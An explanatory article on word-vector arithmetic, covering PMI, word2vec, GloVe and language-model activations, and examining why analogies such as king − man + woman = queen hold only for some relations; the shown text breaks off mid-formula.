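# Word-vector arithmetic and the empty regions of embedding space

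## What is a word vector, and what does it mean to add two of them?

A word vector is a fixed list of numbers that represents a word in a computer program. The program has one list for every word in its vocabulary and works with these lists instead of the spellings. The lists are all the same length, usually between 50 and 1,000 numbers, and words with similar uses have similar lists. Each list also marks a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers. This whole space is called the embedding space, including the points that belong to no word.

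Jurafsky and Martin's widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2025) traces the idea of word vectors to the 1950s, when the psychologist Charles Osgood and colleagues described words by three ratings, for pleasantness, intensity and control. They rated *heartbreak*, for example, 2.5, 5.7 and 3.6. In the same decade, linguists including Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth proposed defining a word's meaning by the words that appear around it. A reader who has never seen the word *ongchoi*, but reads that it is sautéed with garlic and served over rice, will guess that it is a leafy green like spinach. Word vectors combine the two proposals by treating a word as a point and using its neighbours in text to determine where the point lies.

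### Counts, lengths and angles

The simplest word vector is a row of counts. Jurafsky and Martin give these figures from Wikipedia for how often three words occur near *pie*, *data* and *computer*:

| | pie | data | computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| digital | 5 | 1,683 | 1,670 |
| information | 5 | 3,982 | 3,325 |

Each row is a vector of three numbers. A full row would have one number for every word in the vocabulary, most of them zero. Adding two vectors means adding the numbers in matching positions, so *cherry* + *digital* is [447, 1691, 1672].

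The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries: about 442 for *cherry*, 2,371 for *digital* and 5,188 for *information*. The dot product of two vectors multiplies them position by position and adds up the products. For *cherry* and *information* it is 442×5 + 8×3,982 + 2×3,325 = 40,716. Long vectors have large dot products, and frequent words have long count vectors, so the dot product on its own mixes up similarity with frequency. Cosine similarity removes the effect of length:

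cosine(v, w) = (v · w) / (length of v × length of w)

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The cosine similarity is 0.018 for *cherry* and *information*, and 0.996 for *digital* and *information*.

Length still matters when adding vectors. *Digital* is more than five times as long as *cherry*, so their sum points in almost the same direction as *digital*, with a cosine of 0.98 to *digital* and only 0.20 to *cherry*. If one first scales both vectors to length 1, their sum points halfway between them, with a cosine of 0.71 to each. Anyone who adds word vectors therefore has to decide whether to rescale them first.

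Raw counts have another weakness, which is that a word like *the* occurs near almost everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(w, c) = log₂ [ P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c)) ]

Here P(w, c) is the probability of finding the two words together, and P(w) and P(c) are their separate probabilities. The textbook's appendix *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)* uses a small table of 11,716 co-occurrences as an example. By chance, *cherry* and *pie* would appear together about 21 times in that table. They actually appear together 442 times, which gives a PMI of 4.38. *Cherry* and *computer* appear together less often than chance predicts and have a PMI of −6.7. Negative values are unreliable unless the body of text is enormous, because they depend on very rare co-occurrences. Two words that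 each make up one millionth of a text should appear together by chance about once in a trillion pairs. Few collections are large enough to show that they appear together less often than that, so the text provides very little information about unrelated word pairs.

### word2vec and GloVe

Modern methods produce shorter vectors with almost no zeros, and they learn the numbers instead of deriving them from counts. The best known is word2vec, which came out of Google in 2013. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) described two versions. The continuous bag-of-words model averages the vectors of the surrounding words and uses the average to predict the word in the middle. The skip-gram model uses the middle word to predict its neighbours.

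Skip-gram training, in the form with "negative sampling" that Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, introduced, runs as follows. Every word starts with random numbers. In fact it has two vectors, one for its role as the middle word and one for its role as a neighbour. The program moves through a large text and, at a phrase such as "tablespoon of apricot jam", pairs *apricot* with each real neighbour. It also draws some random words, say *aardvark* and *seven*, as false neighbours. It then adjusts the numbers to increase this quantity:

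log σ(c · w) + Σ log σ(−n · w)

where w is the vector for *apricot*, c is the vector of a real neighbour, each n is the vector of a false one, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. In effect the program raises the dot product of *apricot* with *jam* and lowers its dot product with *aardvark*. After a billion words or so, words with similar neighbours have ended up with similar vectors. The usual practice is to keep the middle-word vectors and discard the others, or to add the two sets together.

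The bag-of-words model uses averages of word vectors throughout its training, but only for words that appear together in some text. Skip-gram never adds one word's vector to another's during training, so if the sum of two skip-gram vectors is useful, that is a by-product.

GloVe, short for Global Vectors, starts from a table of counts for the whole text. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, built it on the observation that ratios of probabilities separate words better than the probabilities do. *Solid* is 8.9 times as likely to occur near *ice* as near *steam*, and *gas* is only 0.085 times as likely. *Water*, which goes with both, has a ratio of 1.36, and *fashion*, which goes with neither, 0.96. The method looks for vectors that satisfy, as nearly as possible,

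w · c + b(w) + b(c) = log X(w, c)

where X(w, c) is the number of times the two words occur together (a distant neighbour adds less than a close one) and the two b terms absorb how common each word is. Training minimises the squared error over all pairs that occur at all, with less weight on rare pairs. GloVe also learns two vectors per word, and the published word vector is their sum.

With either method, the individual numbers have no clear interpretation. Quanta Magazine's *How ‘Embeddings’ Encode What Words Mean — Sort Of* compares them to coordinates in interstellar space, which are useful only for telling how close one point is to another.

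### Two kinds of vector in a language model

A word2vec or GloVe vector is the same whatever sentence the word appears in. A language model also uses fixed vectors like these, but only at its input.

Before a model processes a text, a program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token in a large table called the embedding matrix. The token's row in this table is its token embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers in Meta's Llama 3 and 12,288 in OpenAI's GPT-3, according to Quanta Magazine. The model learns these numbers during training, along with all its others.

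From there the vector passes through a stack of layers, from 12 in small models to 96 or more in large ones. Each layer has two main parts. The attention part gathers information from earlier positions in the text by taking weighted sums of vectors computed from them, and the feed-forward part processes each position separately. Both add their output to the vector that is already there. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the step as

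new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

An activation is the vector at a given layer and position. The token *bank* has one embedding, but its activations in a sentence about a pond differ from those in a sentence about a loan, because attention adds information from the words before it. At the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the activation with a vector for each vocabulary item, often that item's embedding, and converts the results into probabilities for the next token.

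Token embeddings and activations have the same length but play different roles. Jurafsky and Martin point out that activations in early layers represent the current token, while those in the highest layers usually represent the next token. Embedding space therefore needs to be distinguished from activation space, which is the set of all possible vectors of an activation's length at a given layer.

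One more step affects any attempt to add vectors in a model. Before the attention part or the feed-forward part reads a vector, layer normalisation rescales it. The standard formula is

LayerNorm(x) = γ × (x − μ)/σ + β

where μ is the average of the vector's entries, σ is here their standard deviation, and γ and β are learned adjustments, one per position. Leaving γ and β aside, [2, 4, 6] becomes [−1.22, 0, 1.22], and so does [20, 40, 60]. Many newer models use a simpler version, RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root of the average squared entry. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Llama, Mistral and Qwen among them. RMSNorm turns [2, 4, 6] into [0.46, 0.93, 1.39], and again ten times the vector gives the same result.

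So the sum of two vectors and their average, which has the same direction and half the length, give the same input to the part of the model that reads them. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that the output of either kind of normalisation lies on an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, whatever vector went in. Length still matters because the normalised copy goes only to the part that reads it, while the original vector stays in the running total. When later layers add to that total, a very long vector changes direction less than a short one.

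### Three tests of a meaningful sum

Any two vectors with the same number of dimensions can be added, whether they represent *cat* and *integral*, *king* and *woman*, or nothing at all, and the sum is always another vector. The arithmetic doesn't distinguish meaningful sums from meaningless ones. "Meaningful" therefore has to be defined by how the sum is interpreted, and researchers have used three different methods of interpreting it.

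The most common way to turn the result into a word is a nearest-neighbour lookup, which computes the cosine between the result and every word vector in the vocabulary and returns the word with the highest cosine. In the first word2vec paper, Mikolov and colleagues used this method on analogies, such as the famous king − man + woman. They excluded the words in the question from the search and counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the expected word, so synonyms counted as mistakes.

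A lookup always returns a word, even if its meaning has little to do with the words in the sum. Suppose the three words in the table above are the whole vocabulary. The nearest word to *cherry* + *digital* is *digital*, with a cosine of 0.983, followed by *information* with 0.979. The analogy procedure excludes the two words that went into the sum, so it would return *information* because no other word is left. A lookup result is more informative alongside its cosine and some idea of the cosine an arbitrary sum would reach.

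Researchers can check word vectors against human judgement. For single words, people rate pairs for similarity. In one collection that Jurafsky and Martin describe, *vanish* and *disappear* score 9.8 out of 10, and *hole* and *agreement* score 0.3. The researcher then ranks the same pairs by cosine and calculates how well this ranking agrees with the one from the ratings. For sums, people rate phrases or sentences, and the researcher uses the cosines between the combined vectors. Mitchell and Lapata (2008) compared addition with multiplication this way in *Vector-based Models of Semantic Composition*. *Understanding Karma Police* instead used ratings of how plausible noun compounds sound, and included compounds that no one had used before.

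This test works even when there is no single word for the result, as is the case for most combinations. But it assumes that people's ratings fairly measure what the vectors contain. *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (2016) concluded that similarity ratings for words are not a suitable way to evaluate word vectors, and called for better methods. Rating phrases is a different task, but it also reduces a long list of numbers to one score.

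A more direct way to interpret a language model's own vectors is to observe how they affect its output. A researcher can replace a token embedding with another vector, or change an activation at a later layer, and see what the model writes. This is possible because every part of the model can process any list of numbers of the right length. The model uses the embedding matrix to look up token vectors at the start and, in many cases, to score tokens at the end, but no step in between checks whether a vector belongs to a real token.

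Like the lookup, the model always produces an answer, because it converts whatever reaches the last layer into probabilities that add up to 1. A fluent sentence therefore does not prove that the vector meant anything. One has to compare it with the output for the original words, or for a random vector of similar size. The test also does not work on unmodified word2vec and GloVe vectors, because a 300-number vector does not fit into a model that takes 4,096, and even one of the right length would use coordinates that the model was not trained on.

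A vector can pass one of these tests and fail another. For instance, the nearest-neighbour lookup ignores the vector's length and returns a single word, whereas a language model passes all the numbers through dozens of layers. A claim that "the sum of two words is meaningful" is therefore incomplete without the kind of vector and the test.

### Why it matters for interpretability

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal numbers to work out what happens inside it. Ferrando and colleagues give the safety and fairness of AI systems as a main reason for this work. Much of it relies on vector addition, with the linear representation hypothesis as a working assumption. In a university lecture, *Linear representation hypothesis, feature superposition*, Zhong (2026) summarises the hypothesis as the view that models represent concepts as directions in activation space, and that an activation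 is roughly a sum of a few of these directions.

On that view, a researcher can read a concept by taking the dot product of an activation with the concept's direction, and can edit the model by adding the direction to the activation, which is called steering. Both methods assume that a sum of directions represents a combination of concepts. If that holds only for some concepts, or only for small changes, the dot product may indicate a concept that plays no part in the model's output, and steering may push the model into a state that no text would produce. The model would still write something in either case, so a researcher could not detect the mistake from the output alone.

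## Does king minus man plus woman equal queen?

In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) reported the best-known result in word-vector arithmetic, that *king* − *man* + *woman* gives a vector very close to that of *queen*. They took their vectors from the input layer of an early language model that had been trained to predict text, not to solve analogies.

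They explained the result by offsets, which are differences between two vectors, such as woman − man. If roughly the same offset leads from *man* to *woman*, from *uncle* to *aunt* and from *king* to *queen*, it represents the relation between a male word and its female counterpart, and adding it to another male word should give that word's counterpart. On a diagram, *man*, *woman*, *queen* and *king* form the corners of a parallelogram.

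The word nearest to king − man + woman is typically *king*. *Queen* comes first only after the program removes the three input words from the list of possible answers, a step that popular accounts usually leave out.

### The procedure and the benchmark

The program answers "*man* is to *woman* as *king* is to what?" with a nearest-neighbour lookup. It computes king + (woman − man), excludes *man*, *woman* and *king*, and returns the remaining word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result.

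Mikolov and colleagues published a benchmark for this procedure along with word2vec. Its 19,544 questions cover 14 relations, with 8,869 questions about meaning and 10,675 about grammar. They wrote lists of word pairs by hand and made questions by combining pairs from the same list, so 68 American cities and their states produced about 2,500 questions. In *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, Linzen (2016) counted the questions for each relation. Capitals and American cities account for 85% of the questions about meaning. The male–female relation has 506 questions, less than 3% of the whole benchmark, so the overall score is a poor measure of how well the procedure works on pairs like king and queen.

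Vectors from the older kind of language model gave correct answers to 9% of the questions about meaning and 37% of those about grammar. The best skip-gram vectors, with 1,000 numbers each and six billion words of training text, reached 66% and 65%. Random guessing would score close to zero with a vocabulary of this size. Some mistakes were near misses. For example, given copper, Cu and uranium, the program returned *plutonium* instead of uranium's chemical symbol. Averaging the offsets of ten example pairs, instead of using one, raised accuracy by about ten percentage points.

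Accuracy also depends heavily on the relation. With Linzen's skip-gram vectors, it ranged from 13% to 90%. It was high for capitals of well-known countries and comparatives such as *bigger*, and low for currencies and adverbs.

### Allowing king as an answer

Linzen ran the procedure again without excluding the input words. In 93% of cases, the nearest word was the one the offset had been added to (*king* in the example). In another 5%, it was the word corresponding to *woman*.

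Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, repeated the test with the widely used word2vec vectors that Google trained on news articles. Accuracy on the benchmark fell from 74% to 21%. They describe a typical answer as "man is to king as woman is to king". Accuracy fell from 75% to 47% for a variant that multiplies and divides cosines instead of adding and subtracting them.

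The exclusion rule has also affected research on social bias. Because *doctor* was an input word, the program could not have returned it in "*he* is to *doctor* as *she* is to *nurse*", an analogy many authors have cited as proof that word vectors contain gender stereotypes. When Nissim and colleagues allowed input words as answers, the program returned *doctor*. Likewise, the answer to "*man* is to *computer programmer* as *woman* is to" changed from *homemaker* to *computer programmer*. Based on other tests, they accept that word vectors contain human biases, but they argue that analogies are the wrong way to measure them.

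### Why the nearest word is king

Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, worked out when the expected answer beats the starting word. Suppose that all word vectors have length 1. The sum is closer to *queen* than to *king* if

(king + woman − man) · (queen − king) > 0

Multiplying out and using the fact that king · king = 1 turns this into

(woman − man) · (queen − king) > 1 − cosine(king, queen)

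The left side is large when the two offsets point the same way, and the right side is large when *king* and *queen* are far apart. If the offsets are equally long, the condition holds when the cosine between them is greater than 0.5, or the angle is less than 60 degrees.

Real offsets are rarely that close to parallel. In the Google News vectors, the average cosine between two offsets of the same relation was about 0.30 for grammatical endings and 0.20 for facts about the world. The sum therefore usually stays closer to *king* than to *queen*.

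Fournier and colleagues found that the offsets are about as long as the word vectors themselves. Adding one moves the vector a long way, but away from every word in the vocabulary, so *king* remains the nearest word even though it is no longer very near. The reason therefore can't be that the offset is too small to move *king* to another word, as Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017) suggested in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*.

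Once the program has crossed out *king*, the winner is often just a close neighbour of *king*. Linzen measured how far this alone would go by dropping parts of the sum. For vectors trained with a window of five words on each side, the overall results were:

| Method (input words excluded) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full sum, king − man + woman | 60% |
| Only the second and third words, woman + king | 31% |
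| Only the third word, king | 24% |

The offset more than doubles the accuracy, which is evidence that it carries information. For some relations, however, it hardly matters. Returning the nearest neighbour of a singular noun gave the correct plural 70% of the time, and even subtracting the offset instead of adding it gave the correct plural 45% of the time.

Linzen also reversed the questions. If *Chicago* and *Illinois* define an offset, the same offset with its sign changed should lead from another state back to its city. Accuracy fell from 69% to 17% for American cities and from 90% to 53% for common capitals. Part of the drop for cities occurs because a state has many cities and no single offset can lead to all of them. A country has only one capital, so the drop for capitals must have another cause, such as the number of other words close to the answer.

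### Which relations hold on a broader test

The original benchmark covers few relations, and mostly easy ones. In 2016 Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka published a harder one, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), with 40 relations of four types, 50 word pairs for each relation and 98,000 questions in all. Rogers and colleagues ran it on GloVe vectors:

| Type of relation | Examples | Input words excluded | Input words allowed |
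|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical endings | student : students, strong : stronger | 59.5% | 10.5% |
| Facts about the world | Athens : Greece, actor : actress | 26.3% | 10.8% |
| Dictionary relations | sofa : couch, up : down | 10.2% | 2.1% |
| Word formation | bake : baker, able : unable | 8.2% | 0.3% |
| All | | 26.1% | 6.0% |

The best predictor of success was how similar the answer already was to the starting word. The procedure found the answer 86% of the time when the cosine between their vectors was between 0.8 and 0.9, but only 1.3% of the time when it was below 0.1. Forms of the same word occur in similar sentences and have similar vectors, which helps explain why the procedure did best on grammatical endings.

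Offsets also vary between word pairs that share a relation. Rogers and colleagues tried to get from *marry* to *remarry* using the offsets of ten different verb pairs. Only the offset from *apply* to *reapply* gave *remarry*. The offset from *acquire* to *reacquire* gave *fiancée*, the one from *tell* to *retell* gave *betrothed*, and several others gave *marries* or *marrying*. The starting word and the expected answer were the same every time, so the different results must come from the offsets.

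Some relations can't be offsets. An offset that turned every word into its opposite would have to take *possible* to *impossible* and *impossible* to *possible*. It would then equal its own negative, and only the zero vector does. The same argument applies to synonyms.

Elsewhere, the exclusion rule makes the procedure look more accurate than it is, but on BATS it rules out some correct answers. The right answer to "*snow* is to *white* as *sugar* is to what?" is *white*, which the program excludes because it appears in the question.

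### Are the offsets parallel?

None of this settles whether word vectors represent relations as directions, because the lookup could be a bad test even if the claim is true. Fournier and colleagues therefore compared the offsets directly instead of using the lookup.

A positive average cosine between offsets isn't enough to show a shared direction. If the names of countries lie in one region of the space and the names of capitals in another, then any line from a country to a capital points roughly the same way, including the line from France to Beijing. The pairing consistency score separates the two effects by comparing the true offsets with offsets from pairs shuffled within each relation. It is the probability that two true offsets have a higher cosine than two shuffled ones. The score is 0.5 if the true offsets are no more parallel than the shuffled ones and 1 if they are always more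 parallel.

They applied it to BATS with word2vec and GloVe vectors, and also with the token embeddings of two language models, BERT and GPT-2:

| Type of relation | word2vec | GloVe | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical endings | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Word formation | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Facts about the world | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Dictionary relations | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

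Grammatical endings have a shared direction in most of these vectors. Word formation does too, even though the lookup procedure does very badly on it. For facts about the world, which include the male–female relation, the shared direction is much weaker than the lookup scores suggest. In word2vec, the average cosine between their offsets was 0.20 for the true pairs and 0.17 after shuffling, so most of the apparent parallelism came from where the two groups of words lie. These cosines are averages over ten relations, so the value may be higher or lower for *king* and *queen* than for, say, animals and their sounds.

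These results are also the best defence of the original claim. Fournier and colleagues recommend abandoning the analogy test, but conclude that several popular sets of word vectors encode linguistic relations. In *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, Fournier and Dunbar (2021) describe the effect as weak, with offsets of the same relation closer to perpendicular than to parallel, but more parallel than chance would produce.

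The lookup can also score vectors too low. With ConceptNet Numberbatch, a set of word vectors built from both a knowledge graph and text, it got only 36% of the questions on grammatical endings right, compared with 69% with word2vec. But Numberbatch had the higher pairing consistency, at 0.92.

Another method of reading the vectors also supports the defenders. Drozd and colleagues introduced LRCos in 2016. It uses all the known pairs of a relation to train a classifier for the kind of word wanted, such as words for women, then looks for a word in that class that is similar to *king*. In tests by Rogers and colleagues, its accuracy on the BATS questions was 44%, whether or not the input words were allowed as answers. The vectors therefore contain much of the information that the offset method misses, though not as one fixed offset that works for every pair. But like the offset method, LRCos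 did better when the answer was close to the starting word.

The offsets are real but weak, and theories of why they should be parallel must explain both. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025), for example, the equation holds exactly for a toy vocabulary of four words.

### Comparison with human judgement

In 1973, before word vectors, the psychologists David Rumelhart and Adele Abrahamson proposed the parallelogram as a model of how people solve analogies, and tested it on the names of animals. Peterson, Chen and Griffiths tested it again with word2vec and GloVe in *Parallelograms revisited*. They asked 486 people to complete analogies such as "*answer* is to *riddle* as *key* is to what?", and collected about 30 answers to each question.

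In each of three sets of questions, only about half of the people asked gave the most common answer, so a benchmark that accepts only one answer per question is stricter than human judgement.

The researchers then ranked the whole vocabulary by similarity to the result of the vector sum and, separately, by plain similarity to the third word, *key*. The two rankings usually placed a human answer at different positions. In these cases, plain similarity placed it higher 54% of the time with word2vec and 57% with GloVe, so the offset did not help predict the full range of people's answers. The sum was slightly better at predicting the most popular answer, but the difference was not statistically significant.

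People in a hurry might just name a related word, so the researchers also asked 823 others to rate how similar the relations in two word pairs were, then compared the ratings with the cosines between the pairs' offsets. The cosines matched the ratings best for pairs of people and their tools, such as *farmer* : *tractor*, and did not predict them at all for synonyms and opposites.

Better vectors would not remove every mismatch. In *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) showed people two word pairs in varying order and asked how similar their relations were. People rated the similarity 4.76 out of 7 when *angry* : *smile* came before *exhausted* : *run*, but 2.36 in the opposite order. Those who saw *angry* : *smile* first probably thought that an angry person doesn't want to smile, just as an exhausted person doesn't want to run. Those who saw *exhausted*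 : *run* first probably thought that running causes exhaustion, but smiling doesn't cause anger. Order significantly changed the ratings for 77 of 500 comparisons, while chance alone would produce about 25. The cosine between two offsets is the same in either order, so no set of word vectors can reproduce this pattern with cosines alone.

### Newer models

The scores for BERT and GPT-2 above concern token embeddings. More recent work has tested activations. Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, gave single words to eleven models, took the vectors that came out at the end, and ran BATS on them with the input words excluded. They added word2vec and GloVe for comparison:

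| Vectors | Kind of model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ada-002 | text-embedding model | 41% |
| Google PaLM 2 Gecko | text-embedding model | 40% |
| GloVe | word vectors | 35% |
| word2vec | word vectors | 32% |
| SBERT | sentence encoder | 24% |
| Llama 2 | language model | 14% |
| Llama 3, Mistral, OLMo | language models | 5% each |
| SimCSE | sentence encoder | 2% |

Text-embedding models and sentence encoders turn a whole text into one vector so that software can compare texts. Two of them beat the old word vectors on analogies, but SimCSE scored near the bottom, so a model built to compare texts is not necessarily good at analogies. The language models' low scores probably have to do with taking vectors from the last layer, where activations usually represent the next token.

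Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, got much better results from Llama 2 by choosing the layer and filtering the activations. They put each word into a fixed phrase, such as "She travelled to Athens", and took the activation at its last token. An activation holds information about spelling and grammar as well as meaning, and they suspected that the spelling and grammar interfere with the arithmetic. Earlier work had identified attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer, that copy a word's meaning from one place in a text to another. They combined the weights of 80 such heads into one matrix and multiplied each activation by it, which keeps mainly the information these heads read.

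Filtering the activations raised the share of correct nearest words from 47% to 80%, with results such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing. For capitals, the arithmetic was as accurate as the model's own answers when the prompt included five examples. A second filter, built from heads that copy exact spellings, worked better for grammatical changes such as coding − code + dance = dancing. Keeping only the 256 strongest of the filter's 4,096 dimensions did not reduce accuracy, which suggests that the relations occupy a small part of activation space.

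The input words apparently remained possible answers here, since many of the remaining errors were input words. But the only candidates were words from the same task, such as countries and their capitals. Choosing *Beijing* from that list is far easier than finding it among the 80,000 or so words that Mahajan and colleagues used, so the 80% shows that the filter helps but can't be compared with the scores in the table.

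## Why does the arithmetic work for some relations?

Word2vec and GloVe learn only from how often pairs of words occur near each other, with no training on analogies. The parallel offsets in their vectors, though weak, must therefore come from those counts. An explanation has to show how training turns counts into vectors, and why the counts for *king* and *queen* differ in a similar way to those for *man* and *woman*.

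### From counts to vectors

In 2014, Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg worked out where skip-gram training with negative sampling would end up if the vectors could have as many dimensions as they needed. For a word w and a neighbour c, real co-occurrences push the dot product up and draws of c as a false neighbour push it down. With k false neighbours for each real one, the two effects balance when

P(w, c) × σ(−w · c) = k × P(w) × P(c) × σ(w · c)

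Since σ(x)/σ(−x) = eˣ, solving for the dot product gives

w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

The logarithms here are natural, so the PMI of *cherry* and *pie* is 3.04 instead of the 4.38 given by base-2 logarithms. With five false neighbours, their dot product should therefore settle at about 1.43.

Multiplying the word vectors by the neighbour vectors therefore reproduces a table of PMI values, apart from the constant log k. Mathematicians call this factorising the table. The fit is only approximate, because the table for 10,000 words has 100 million entries, while two sets of 300-dimensional vectors contain only six million numbers. Fournier and Dunbar tested the fit on 100 million characters of Wikipedia, with training settings chosen to favour a close match. The correlation between a word's actual vector and the one calculated from the PMI table averaged 0.64 and reached 0.825 for *king*.

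GloVe fits the logarithms of the counts directly, but its two bias terms give it more freedom. Allen and Hospedales (2019) conjecture in *Analogies Explained* that the same reasoning applies to GloVe, perhaps more weakly.

### The ratio condition

When Pennington and colleagues introduced GloVe, they suggested that an analogy works if it satisfies a condition on ratios:

p(x | king) / p(x | queen) ≈ p(x | man) / p(x | woman)

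Here p(x | king) is the probability of finding the word x near *king*, and the condition has to hold for every x in the vocabulary. In examples from *RAND-WALK* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2015), both ratios are above 1 when x is *he* or *Henry*, below 1 when x is *she* or *dress*, and close to 1 when x is *food*.

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, proved that if the vectors fit the PMI table exactly, an exact version of this condition is equivalent to equal offsets. The logarithm of the left side is PMI(x, king) − PMI(x, queen), because the overall frequency of x cancels. Replacing each PMI with a dot product, where log k cancels too, gives

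x · (king − queen) = x · (man − woman)

where x now stands for that word's neighbour vector. The difference between the two offsets is therefore perpendicular to the neighbour vector of every word. Together these vectors span all the dimensions of the space, and only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them, so the offsets must be equal. The argument also works in reverse.

Real words satisfy the condition only roughly. *Bee* is much more common near *queen* than near *king*, but its frequency shows no such difference between *woman* and *man*. The condition should hold best when changing the word affects the surrounding text in the same way whatever the starting word. Making a noun plural does this, since *these*, *many* and *are* become more likely near *students* than near *student*, and near *cars* than near *car*. Replacing *sofa* with *couch* has no such regular effect. This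 fits the direct measurements by Fournier and colleagues, who found a clear shared direction for grammatical endings and almost none for dictionary relations.

### Words as lists of attributes

The proof doesn't explain why the ratios match. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Karkada, Bahri and Wyart derive the match from a simple model of vocabulary. In the model, each word is a list of attributes, such as royal or not and feminine or masculine, each with the value +1 or −1. The main assumption is that each attribute affects a word's neighbours in text independently of the other attributes.

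In the simplest version, each attribute has a strength s between 0 and 1. It multiplies the chance rate of co-occurrence by 1 + s if two words have the same value and by 1 − s if they have different values. Suppose that the strength is 0.8 for royal and 0.5 for female. *King* and *queen* agree on the first attribute and differ on the second, so they occur together 1.8 × 0.5 = 0.9 times as often as chance predicts. The full table is:

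| | king | queen | man | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| queen | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| man | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| woman | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

Dividing the *king* row by the *queen* row gives 3, ⅓, 3, ⅓, and dividing the *man* row by the *woman* row gives the same four numbers. The ratio condition holds exactly, because the factor for royalty cancels.

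Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. In this example,

PMI = −0.65 + 1.10 × (royal × royal) + 0.55 × (female × female)

where each bracket multiplies the two words' values for that attribute. For *king* and *queen* this is −0.65 + 1.10 − 0.55 = −0.10, the logarithm of 0.9. In real vocabularies one value is usually rarer than the other, since most words are not royal. The general formula therefore has an extra term for each word's own attributes:

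PMI(i, j) = constant + Σ ηₖ(aₖ + bₖ) + Σ γₖaₖbₖ

Here aₖ and bₖ are the values of attribute k for the two words, γₖ measures how strongly the attribute affects co-occurrence, and ηₖ is zero if both values are equally common.

Vectors that reproduce such a table consist of a fixed vector B, the same for all words, plus or minus one direction for each attribute. With R for royal and F for female, *king* is B + R − F, *man* is B − R − F and *woman* is B − R + F. Then

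king − man + woman = B + R + F = queen

In terms of attributes alone, this is (+1, −1) − (−1, −1) + (−1, +1) = (+1, +1).

The logarithm is essential. With the raw rows of the table, king − man + woman is [2.5, 1.1, −1.5, 1.9], which is closer to the row for *king* than to the row for *queen*. With the logarithms of the same rows, it equals the row for *queen*.

### Comparison with Wikipedia

To test the model, Korchinski and colleagues counted co-occurrences in Wikipedia for a vocabulary of 10,000 words and made vectors directly from the resulting table, without word2vec. Any symmetric table is a sum of patterns. Each pattern (an eigenvector) has a number for every word, and its contribution to a pair's entry is the product of the two words' numbers and the pattern's strength (its eigenvalue). Vectors with 100 dimensions keep the 100 strongest patterns.

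In the model, the PMI table has one pattern for each attribute and one constant pattern. If the vectors include only the constant and royal patterns, *king* and *queen* are identical and the analogy has no unique answer. Adding the female pattern separates them. A table of raw ratios, without the logarithm used in PMI, also has patterns for combinations of attributes, such as royal times female, and these spoil the arithmetic when the vectors have enough dimensions to include them. In simulations with eight attributes, the PMI table gave perfect accuracy from eight dimensions upwards, however much the attributes differed in strength.

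For Wikipedia, the researchers used Mikolov's analogy benchmark. Accuracy rose as they added dimensions, at different rates for different relations. The logarithmic table did better than the raw one, and its accuracy levelled off at high dimensions, as the model predicts. Scores on this benchmark are weaker evidence than a direct measurement of the offsets.

More surprisingly, the model predicts that analogies survive when the training text contains no co-occurrences of the paired words, such as *king* with *queen*. Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos had found this in 2020. Korchinski and colleagues deleted such pairs from their Wikipedia table, one relation at a time, and accuracy hardly fell. *Queen* does not have to appear near *king* for the vectors to reflect the difference, because co-occurrences with words such as *she* and *dress* already provide the information. In the model, the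 deletion removes only one entry from each row, or one in 256 with eight attributes, which is too little to disturb the main patterns. It does damage only when the vectors have so many dimensions that they also fit the irregularities it leaves.

The model starts with a word for every combination of attributes, which no language has. But in a simulation with 12 attributes, the researchers kept a random 15% of the 4,096 possible words and added noise. Dropping the other words removed over 97% of the table, and analogies still worked very well with 12 or more dimensions.

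### Why real offsets are only roughly parallel

Offsets are exactly parallel in the model without noise, but the average cosine between real offsets is only about 0.2 to 0.3. One reason is that attributes are not fully independent. For example, *queen* means more than "royal" and "female" because it can also refer to a bee or a chess piece.

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, studied this effect in a small neural network that learns two yes-or-no concepts. Besides a direction for each concept, its vectors contain an interaction, a direction I whose sign depends on the combination of the two. For the royal example, the offset from male to female is then proportional to F + I for royalty and F − I for commoners. If F and I are perpendicular, the cosine between the two offsets is

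(1 − ν) / (1 + ν)

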